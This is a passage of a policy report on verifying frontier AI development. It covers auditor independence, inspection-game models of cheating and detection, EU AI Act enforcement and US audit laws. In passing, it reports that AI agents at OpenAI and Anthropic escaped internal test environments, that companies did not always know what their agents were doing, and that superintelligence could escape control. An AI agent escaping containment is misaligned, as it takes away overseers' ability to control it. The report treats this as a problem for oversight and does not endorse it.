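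Each country also has reason to suspect that a slowdown would favour the other. The United States would give up some of its lead, while China might be held in second place. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump's remarks on 20 November fit that description. He said the two countries could establish safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports, which leaves little room for an international agency.

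Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November an international group that includes Chinese scholars published a paper on the possibilities and limits of checking AI commitments between the two countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could let the countries cooperate on more risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its promises. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

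## Which impartiality rules carry over to AI

Whether a rival government or a neutral agency sends inspectors into an AI company, people who rely on the findings will want to know who chose and paid the inspectors. The table compares seven arrangements on the seven questions that apply to any verifier.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | US bank examiners | Chemical challenge inspection (OPCW) | Nuclear inspection (IAEA) | Korean armistice | Northern Ireland disarmament |
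|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | OpenAI | A federal agency | The OPCW's director-general | The IAEA, with the country's consent | Each side nominates two countries | Two governments jointly |
| Who pays? | Donors | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Large banks pay fees but do not set examiners' pay | Member states | Member states, partly through voluntary contributions | Home governments supply the officers | The same two governments |
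| What may it see? | Roughly what risk staff see | Records for agreed tasks | All books and records | Any site, with secrets shielded | Declared material, and more under the Additional Protocol | Mainly announced shipments | Weapons the groups produce |
| Whom may it question? | Willing staff | For Apollo, staff OpenAI selects | Bank staff, under oath | Plant staff, with government escorts nearby | It measures more than it questions | Officers, who can refuse | Group representatives |
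| What may it publish? | Findings, minus narrow redactions | Findings, minus redactions | Nothing without the agency's permission | A report to governments | Reports to governments | Reports to the two sides | A conclusion without the details |
| Who settles disputes? | No neutral body | For Transluce, a committee of OpenAI's foundation | The agency | The Executive Council | The Board of Governors | Nobody has a casting vote | The commission itself |
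| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing agreed | Nothing announced | Orders, fines or removal of managers | Members can suspend the state's rights | Referral to the UN Security Council | Negotiation | The governments decide |

### Four features of AI

A rule that works in a bank or a chemical plant may not work in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI companies change their models and the software around them so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The evidence auditors examine is also valuable in itself, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

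Few experts are free of ties to the companies. In January 2026, specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the developers. AI also has no agreed measure comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Companies and auditors have not agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new review.

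### Appointment

The rule that an outside party appoints the verifier carries over to AI with changes. None of the five older arrangements in the table let the inspected party choose its verifier alone, but Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own. If a government made the choice instead, it would have to recognise a competent assessor, and many of the people who could advise it work for the companies or the assessors.

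US prosecutors need less expertise to choose a company's monitor because the company proposes three candidates, which they only have to accept or reject. In AI, three candidates might include most of the organisations qualified for a particular task, in which case the power to remove an assessor later would matter more than the initial choice. The FTC has this power over Facebook's assessor.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). None of its five conditions covers who appoints the evaluators, but the signatories want companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. A company would then gain less from choosing one lenient assessor, though it could still choose several lenient ones.

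### Pay

The rule that a verifier's pay should not depend on the inspected party carries over to AI almost unchanged. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies could each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, so even the smallest contribution would probably cover one.

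The fund's weak point is that companies would contribute voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked a finding could later stop paying, just as a donor could have stopped supporting the IAEA's additional monitoring in Iran. A compulsory levy, like UNMOVIC's fixed share of Iraqi oil revenue, would prevent this. Brundage and colleagues mention levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best.

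Assessors currently have different policies. Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the party that commissions its work to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects any fee that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation. But an assessor with a fixed fee may still soften a finding in the hope of getting more work. METR avoids this pressure over payment, but it could still soften a finding to keep its access.

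Financial auditing's limit on income from a single client does not carry over to AI. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI assessor with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that assessors could also work for other kinds of customers.

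### Instructions and personal ties

A contract with an AI assessor could copy the IAEA's ban on outside instructions almost word for word. The ban should cover methods as well as conclusions, because a company that picks the tests can often predict the result. According to UA.News, Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and time periods. Agreeing on a scope beforehand is reasonable, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change it if they find something important.

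A rule against taking instructions does not cover friendships between verifiers and the people whose work they check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

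This is a serious objection, but applying the accountants' standard now would exclude many of the people most able to find problems. A more practical rule would require evaluators to declare such ties and would bar anyone who has them from leading the assessment. The stricter standard will become more realistic as more people learn to do the work.

### Objections to individual inspectors

A company should be able to object to an individual evaluator, such as someone about to join a competitor. The IAEA lets a country reject inspectors at any time, and Iran used this right to remove experienced ones. A right to object at any time fails in AI because a company could do similar damage with fewer objections, since only a handful of people may be able to interpret its training records.

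The OPCW does not let an inspected party object to an inspector once it has notice of an inspection. This rule carries over to AI with a small change. The company should also have to justify each objection to someone outside it, because a rejected AI assessor may have no replacement, whereas the OPCW can recruit one from nearly 200 countries.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotating assessors between AI companies would not work for now. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors who work with a single AI company to rotate, as bank examiners do, but an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would know the secrets of both. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks of its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Rotation would add to that fear, and in a team of six it would also waste knowledge that takes months to acquire. Bringing in a new outside reader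 for each report would provide some of the same benefit.

Cooling-off periods carry over to AI with some changes. Making auditors wait a year before joining a company they have assessed does little harm. But a long wait before former employees can audit their old company would exclude those who left recently, who know best where the company might hide something. Brundage and colleagues would let them work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. Requiring former employees to sell their shares would be harsh, because many AI companies are private and their shares are hard to sell quickly.

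### Managed access

Managed access works well when inspectors can get the evidence they need without seeing the secret. A chemical plant, for example, can cover its catalyst while inspectors test for a different substance. In AI, the evidence is often the secret itself. A company can hardly explain why its research has sped up without revealing the methods responsible, although it can show that two checkpoints match without revealing the weights. Managed access therefore works in AI for narrow factual questions, such as whether training stopped, but largely fails for broad judgements about risk or progress.

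Verifying AI also requires protecting the verifier's secrets. Chemical inspectors can publish their list of banned substances without making it much easier to cheat, but a developer that sees an evaluator's questions can train its model to answer them. *Position* (2025) argues that effective evaluation must protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without permission. Evaluators could add marked data to their tests to help them discover later whether a company had broken that promise.

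Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Private evidence and a public conclusion

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see more than the public can and allows them to publish their reasoned conclusions.

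The disarmament commission in Northern Ireland worked in a similar way, but part of its task was simpler. Anyone present could see the IRA's weapons being put beyond use, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on the method. The rule carries over unchanged if the conclusion is that a particular training run stopped, but a second assessor should also see the evidence if the conclusion depends on interpretation. Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with access to the full report to be able to reproduce its key steps.

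Many commercial secrets in AI soon lose their value as methods change, so redactions made for commercial reasons could expire after a year unless the company showed that publication would still cause harm. Information about weapons or unrepaired security flaws should stay secret for longer.

Because AI changes quickly, an assessment's conclusions also need to expire. A company can change a model the day after it is assessed, whereas a finding that weapons have been destroyed remains true. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold.

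### Disputes

The rule that a named body settles disputes carries over to AI, with changes to the body's membership and timetable. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access, which would be more than half of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. The chemical inspectors' Executive Council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, which suggests that a standing body can act quickly if its rules require it.

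GovAI lists four options for an evaluator who wants to escalate a concern: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the company's board, or a government body. Only a government body is clearly outside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose independent arbitration. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would make delay less useful to a company with something to hide.

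### Supervision of the verifier

The impartiality rule that AI most obviously lacks is supervision of the verifiers. The rule carries over with changes, because a supervisor would need technical knowledge and independence from a small profession. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit overseer. It would accredit assessors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who broke the rules. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

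The supervisor could also have a second team repeat an assessment with the same access. Even without an agreed measure of risk, disagreement between the teams would at least show how much a conclusion depended on who reached it. The supervisor could also hear from evaluators whose managers had softened their findings, a problem Beim found at the New York Fed. But creating a supervisor would probably require legislation, which takes much longer than a few weeks, and the supervisor would compete with the assessors for staff.

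### Stricter rules for greater assurance

Not every assessment needs all these protections. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He and his colleagues link independence rules to their four proposed levels of assurance.

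| Level of assurance | Rules on independence | Example of a possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| Moderate | Cooling-off periods, income from several sources and published terms | The company followed its own release procedure for this model |
| High | Payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted report | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed limit |
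| Very high | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | The company kept to agreed restrictions on training, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An arrangement can meet some of the rules for a high assurance level without reaching that level. At Anthropic, METR already meets the high-assurance rule on payment, but nobody has announced an oversight body to inspect METR's work. The lower levels cannot rule out a hidden training run, so verifying a pause requires rules that the industry is not yet ready to apply.

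AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to avoid ties to AI companies. The Decoder reports that the institute raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of those companies. Brundage said these donors wanted more accountability, but a strict independence rule would still require an auditor to disclose such gifts.

### What the IAEA's methods add

Impartiality matters less if a verifier's conclusion does not depend on a single source. The IAEA combines what a country reports, what inspectors collect and other information, such as news reports and satellite images. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate countries in this way and looks for equivalents in AI. She discusses three in detail:

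- A public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from companies or governments. The IAEA's version updates twice a day, and analysts correct its automatic labels.
- Voluntary reports on matters such as compute use are moderately feasible. Companies already publish some information about their models, but they could stop.
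- Complete hardware inventories, submitted confidentially, have low feasibility because nobody has the authority to demand them.

Krawec's ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easiest tool reveals the least about internal decisions. A public database might contradict a company's account of how many chips it bought, but it could hardly show whether a training run stopped on a particular day. An inventory would help a verifier check that, but an inspector would have to confirm the inventory. Comparing sources therefore transfers well to AI, while material accounting transfers only to chips and the computing they do.

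### An illustrative procedure

The following illustrative procedure combines the rules that carry over to AI. It again uses the invented company Tarn, which announces a two-week pause in training.

1. A fund financed by a compulsory levy publishes an annual list of accredited evaluators and their ties to AI companies. Tarn has 14 days to object to individuals, and a panel from outside the industry judges its reasons.
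2. When Tarn announces the pause, the fund draws a lead organisation by lot from those that have no recent business with Tarn. A team arrives within two days, and Tarn must preserve all its records in the meantime.
3. The team examines job logs and checkpoints and interviews staff in private. An arbitrator settles any dispute over access within 24 hours, and the team reports any unjustified refusal as evidence against Tarn.
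4. The team finishes a draft within seven days of the end of the pause. Tarn then has three days to correct factual errors and request redactions on grounds fixed beforehand. The arbitrator has two more days to decide on contested redactions.
5. Meanwhile, a second organisation, also drawn by lot, reads the full draft and evidence and writes a short opinion on whether the conclusion follows.
6. The fund publishes the report and the second opinion 12 days after the pause ends. The report states when its conclusion will lapse, and commercial redactions expire after a year unless the arbitrator extends them.
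7. A supervisory body has another team repeat a sample of assessments each year and can withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

The procedure would be fast enough for a pause of this length, but it needs enough qualified organisations. If only four could do the work and two had recent business with Tarn, the other two would have to fill both roles, and the draw would decide only which of them led.

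## Why parties accept or refuse verification

Even an impartial verifier is of little use if the party it wants to inspect refuses access. Where no law compels inspection, companies and governments will accept it only if they expect to gain more than they lose.

A party that accepts verification can gain assurance about its rivals, because an agreement that opens one party to inspection usually opens the others too. It can also gain credibility with people who would otherwise doubt its word, or relief from penalties, as Iran did under its 2015 nuclear agreement. In return, it gives up secrets, some freedom to change its plans, and the option to cheat. Parties rarely mention losing the option to cheat, but that loss is the easiest to analyse.

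### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other tries to detect the violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a version by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover. The inspected party can count the visits and chooses when to cheat.

A simpler version uses three quantities: the gain g from undetected cheating, the loss L from detected cheating, and the overall probability of detection p. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)g − pL, and the value of complying is zero. Complying therefore has the higher expected value when pL > (1 − p)g, or equivalently when p > g/(g + L).

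| What the party believes | g | L | Compliance pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating would bring a modest advantage | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Cheating would bring a decisive lead | 160 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Cheating would bring a decisive lead, but the penalty is 16 times heavier | 160 | 640 | 0.2 |

An inspector who catches one violation in four is enough to deter cheating in the first row. In the second row, cheating against the same inspector has an expected value of 110 (0.75 × 160 − 0.25 × 40). The only change is that the party believes the prize is larger, and that belief does not have to be true. The heavier penalty in the third row would offset the larger prize, but a party with a decisive lead may be too powerful for anyone to punish, in which case L shrinks as g grows.

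Detection probabilities as high as 0.8 are hard to achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32. Over three annual audits it rises to 0.686 (1 − 0.68³). One audit is enough to reach the detection probability in the first row of the table, but reaching the one in the second row would take five. The calculation assumes that the fault stays in place until someone finds it, but an AI company could complete several training runs in five years.

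### What the game leaves out

Inspectors also respond to incentives, so p is not fixed, as the simple version assumes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a game in which the inspector chooses how often to inspect. In the only equilibrium, both sides act partly at random, so some violations always continue.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties". When the penalty rises, inspectors can deter cheating with fewer inspections, so in equilibrium they inspect less. How often the other side cheats then depends on what inspectors gain from finding violations and what inspections cost them, not on the size of the penalty. In laboratory experiments, heavier punishment reduced inspection but also discouraged offenders more than the theory predicts. Larger fines therefore probably help, though a regulator that raises them should make sure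 that inspectors keep inspecting.

Inspectors can also accuse an honest party by mistake, which is unfair and weakens deterrence. Suppose they accuse honest parties 10% of the time and the penalty is again 40. An honest party then loses 4 on average, and with g = 10 the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.2 to 0.28 ((10 + 4)/50).

The game's biggest omission is the decision to let inspectors in, because it begins after they have been admitted. A party that does not want to cheat may still refuse inspection if the inspection itself would harm it.

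### When openness helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money. A country could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect anywhere it liked, so fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare.

They argue that an agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose the inspected country to attack. No inspection can then satisfy both sides. If a new method raised the safe limit to 70%, inspections with a 60% to 70% chance of detection would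 work.

Coe and Vaynman test this on several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. A country may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. Britain opposed them partly because they would have shown how few war supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

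The INF Treaty on missiles shows the opposite change. Narrower inspections replaced the American demand for access anywhere at any time. They included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. In recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, officials discussed whether inspections threatened the regime's internal security. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sensitive places, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if doing so had been safe, and that the 2003 war would then have been avoided. Their evidence supports the first conclusion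 better than the second, because the United States had made removing Saddam Hussein its official policy in 1998.

### The same problem in AI

An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives this as an example of information that verification could expose by accident. A hostile government could use it to steal a model's weights or sabotage the chips. A company also risks having a competitor copy its methods. Baker and colleagues note that fear of security leaks has historically mattered more to the politics of verification than fear for trade secrets. In AI these concerns are hard to separate because a method that gives a company its lead may also give its country a military advantage.

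The problem is worse when military and civilian work look alike, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) discuss in *Dual Use Deception*. Following their work, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that inspectors must see more when they cannot easily distinguish the two, and that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed. It gives better prospects to an agreement covering only superintelligence, even if monitoring still reveals more than it should.

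The inspection game suggests why an agreement not to build superintelligence might work. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control would gain little by secretly building it first, so even mediocre inspections could deter it. The same inspectors and penalty might not deter a government that expects to stay in control, because it would expect a decisive lead from building first. The scientific argument about loss of control is therefore important for verification.

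A rival has a fair chance of noticing a large data centre without inspectors, as with battleships, but post-training is harder to detect that way, as with work inside aircraft factories.

Governments can reduce the conflict in advance. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether the inspected party complied. In principle this would remove the conflict, but both sides must trust the third party, and Iran's accusations against the IAEA show that such trust can fail.

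### What AI companies stand to gain

A leading AI company has good reason to support outside checks, because they make its safety claims more credible and, if compulsory, also apply to its main competitors. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois law that requires annual audits. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a voluntary framework designed to match the laws of Illinois, California and New York, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

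A company gives up little today by endorsing audits that begin in 2028, and much more by giving a particular assessor access to a particular training run. OpenAI gave less of that access than Sam Altman had promised. Anthropic gave METR fuller access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. Both companies apparently value credibility but are most reluctant to reveal the methods that keep them ahead.

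A company that is behind may like a pause that would hold back the leader. But inspectors might reveal to the lagging company's customers and investors how far behind it is, much as they would have revealed Britain's empty stores.

### Leading and trailing states

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Each government would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had done so.

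Amir doubts that verification can solve this, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent that are spread across the world economy. His doubt is reasonable for finished models and new methods, but large training runs still need many chips in one place or in several connected ones. He would rather governments adopt restraints that benefit each of them whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal force and emergency communication between the major powers. In the terms of the game, g is then close to zero, so hardly any inspection is necessary. However, this approach leaves out the decisions on which cheating would be most tempting.

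### Investors, employees and verifiers

Investors have mixed interests. Those who own shares in only one AI company may want it to keep its secrets and its lead, although they would also want to know about problems that could lead to lawsuits. Investors who own shares in several competing companies would lose less from a pause that binds all of those companies. A company about to sell shares to the public has another reason to influence when an outside finding appears and how much it reveals.

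Employees can want verification for the industry and still fear it personally. More than a thousand signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Many own shares, so a slowdown could cost them money, but verification would at least assure them that competitors were slowing down too. However, an employee who speaks to a verifier takes the risk alone, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest.

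Verifiers also have reasons to accept, since access gives them knowledge, influence and a better chance of future work. But a verifier that accepts too little access lends its reputation to a company it cannot properly assess, which is probably why Apollo Research complained in public. A verifier that finds nothing wrong for several years can also save money by looking less carefully, and its clients are unlikely to object. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites research by Bova and colleagues that identified declining incentives for vigilance in AI auditing markets.

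### The European Union's powers

A law changes these calculations by penalizing refusal. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also interview company staff during investigations and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

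The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent the developers of some of the most advanced models legally binding questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and it is building secure test environments to do so.

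In the autumn, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that developers of very capable models have to use outside experts to test them. She also said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which limits what a legal duty to report can reveal.

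On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, but it may first have to establish that the Act applies, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during that research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

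### State laws and a stalled federal bill

American lawmakers have tried several approaches. The California entries in this table describe the bills as drafted in 2025.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Outside assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | An annual audit by an independent third party | Signed on 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
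| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to take part | Certification by private bodies that the state designates | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Auditors must enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct | Introduced in 2025, with enrolment planned from January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Mainly the largest developers and most advanced models | Review by organisations that the government licenses | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not passed |

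Illinois was the first state to require such audits. From January 2027, its law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance. A year later, large developers must also publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will receive the full audit reports, and the public will get redacted summaries.

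According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must explain how a developer weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer followed its own procedure for those two decisions. Hunton's list of subjects does not include starting or pausing a training run. The developer also writes the framework and hires the auditor, an arrangement with the same weakness as PwC's early assessments of Facebook. A company can comply with a lax framework and still take large risks.

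Penalties in Illinois are also small for companies of this size, at up to $3 million per violation according to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million. If the chance of detection is 0.32, as in the example above, a fine deters a violation only if the violation is worth less than 47% of the fine (0.32/0.68). At the maximum fines, that is about $1.4 million in Illinois and $282 million in the EU. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding would cost a company more than the fine, but $1.4 million is very little compared with the value of releasing a frontier model a month early.

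SB 813 would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This could persuade companies that see little value in credibility alone to accept verification, but it would also create a market for lenient certifiers unless the state supervised them closely. AB 1405 dealt with auditors and gave people a way to report their misconduct, but it did not require any AI company to have an audit.

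The FRONTIER Act would go further than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the event of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

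Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because licensed verifiers would compete to develop better methods and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work was poor. The risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to stay vigilant, although competition alone could just as easily favour the least demanding verifiers. Fathom also wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

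The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. One obstacle is the bill's effect on the states. Trahan's office said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If the House does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets, someone will have to introduce it again.

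### Whether compulsion reduces candour

The best argument for a law is that voluntary access depends on the goodwill of the company under inspection, and a company with something to hide can decline. In May 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission wanted to examine two new models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to its model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much broader access than OpenAI gave any of its assessors. How much an outsider sees therefore varies with the company, the outsider and the timing.

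Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that the White House accord does not require companies to report incidents to regulators. They want binding federal rules under which an industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors. They also show that a law alone would not be enough. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. An agency that cannot afford to inspect companies is unlikely to detect violations, however large the fines are.

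The argument for voluntary access is that people say more when their answers can't be used to punish them. METR's evaluators can talk to Anthropic's staff almost as colleagues, whereas a company that receives a formal legal request will probably have its lawyers write the reply. The inspection game supports this argument. Suppose a fault carries a fine of 40 and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding it. Staying silent has an expected cost of 12, so a company that considers only money will report the fault only if reporting costs less than 12. A law that fines companies the full 40 even when they come forward would therefore discourage reporting.

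Lawmakers can keep verification mandatory and still encourage companies to be frank by setting much lower penalties for faults that a company reports promptly than for those it hides. Confidentiality can also encourage frankness, as it does in US bank supervision.

Voluntary access also depends partly on the law. When Anthropic admitted METR in October, the Commission already had its new powers, Illinois had passed its law and the FTC had opened an investigation. Companies that expect regulation have good reason to show that they can manage without it, and might offer less if the threat of regulation disappeared. The case for law is therefore stronger on the basic terms, such as who must accept inspection, who chooses the inspectors and what happens to a company that lies. Voluntary arrangements can go beyond these terms, as METR's access at Anthropic already goes beyond anything Illinois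 will require in 2028.

There is little direct evidence so far on whether companies are more candid when they disclose voluntarily or when they are compelled to. The Hugging Face attack could provide some, because OpenAI chose to publish a technical report on it in August and has since had to answer the Commission's questions about that summer's incidents. Comparing the report with OpenAI's answers would show whether compulsion revealed anything new, but the Commission has not published the answers.
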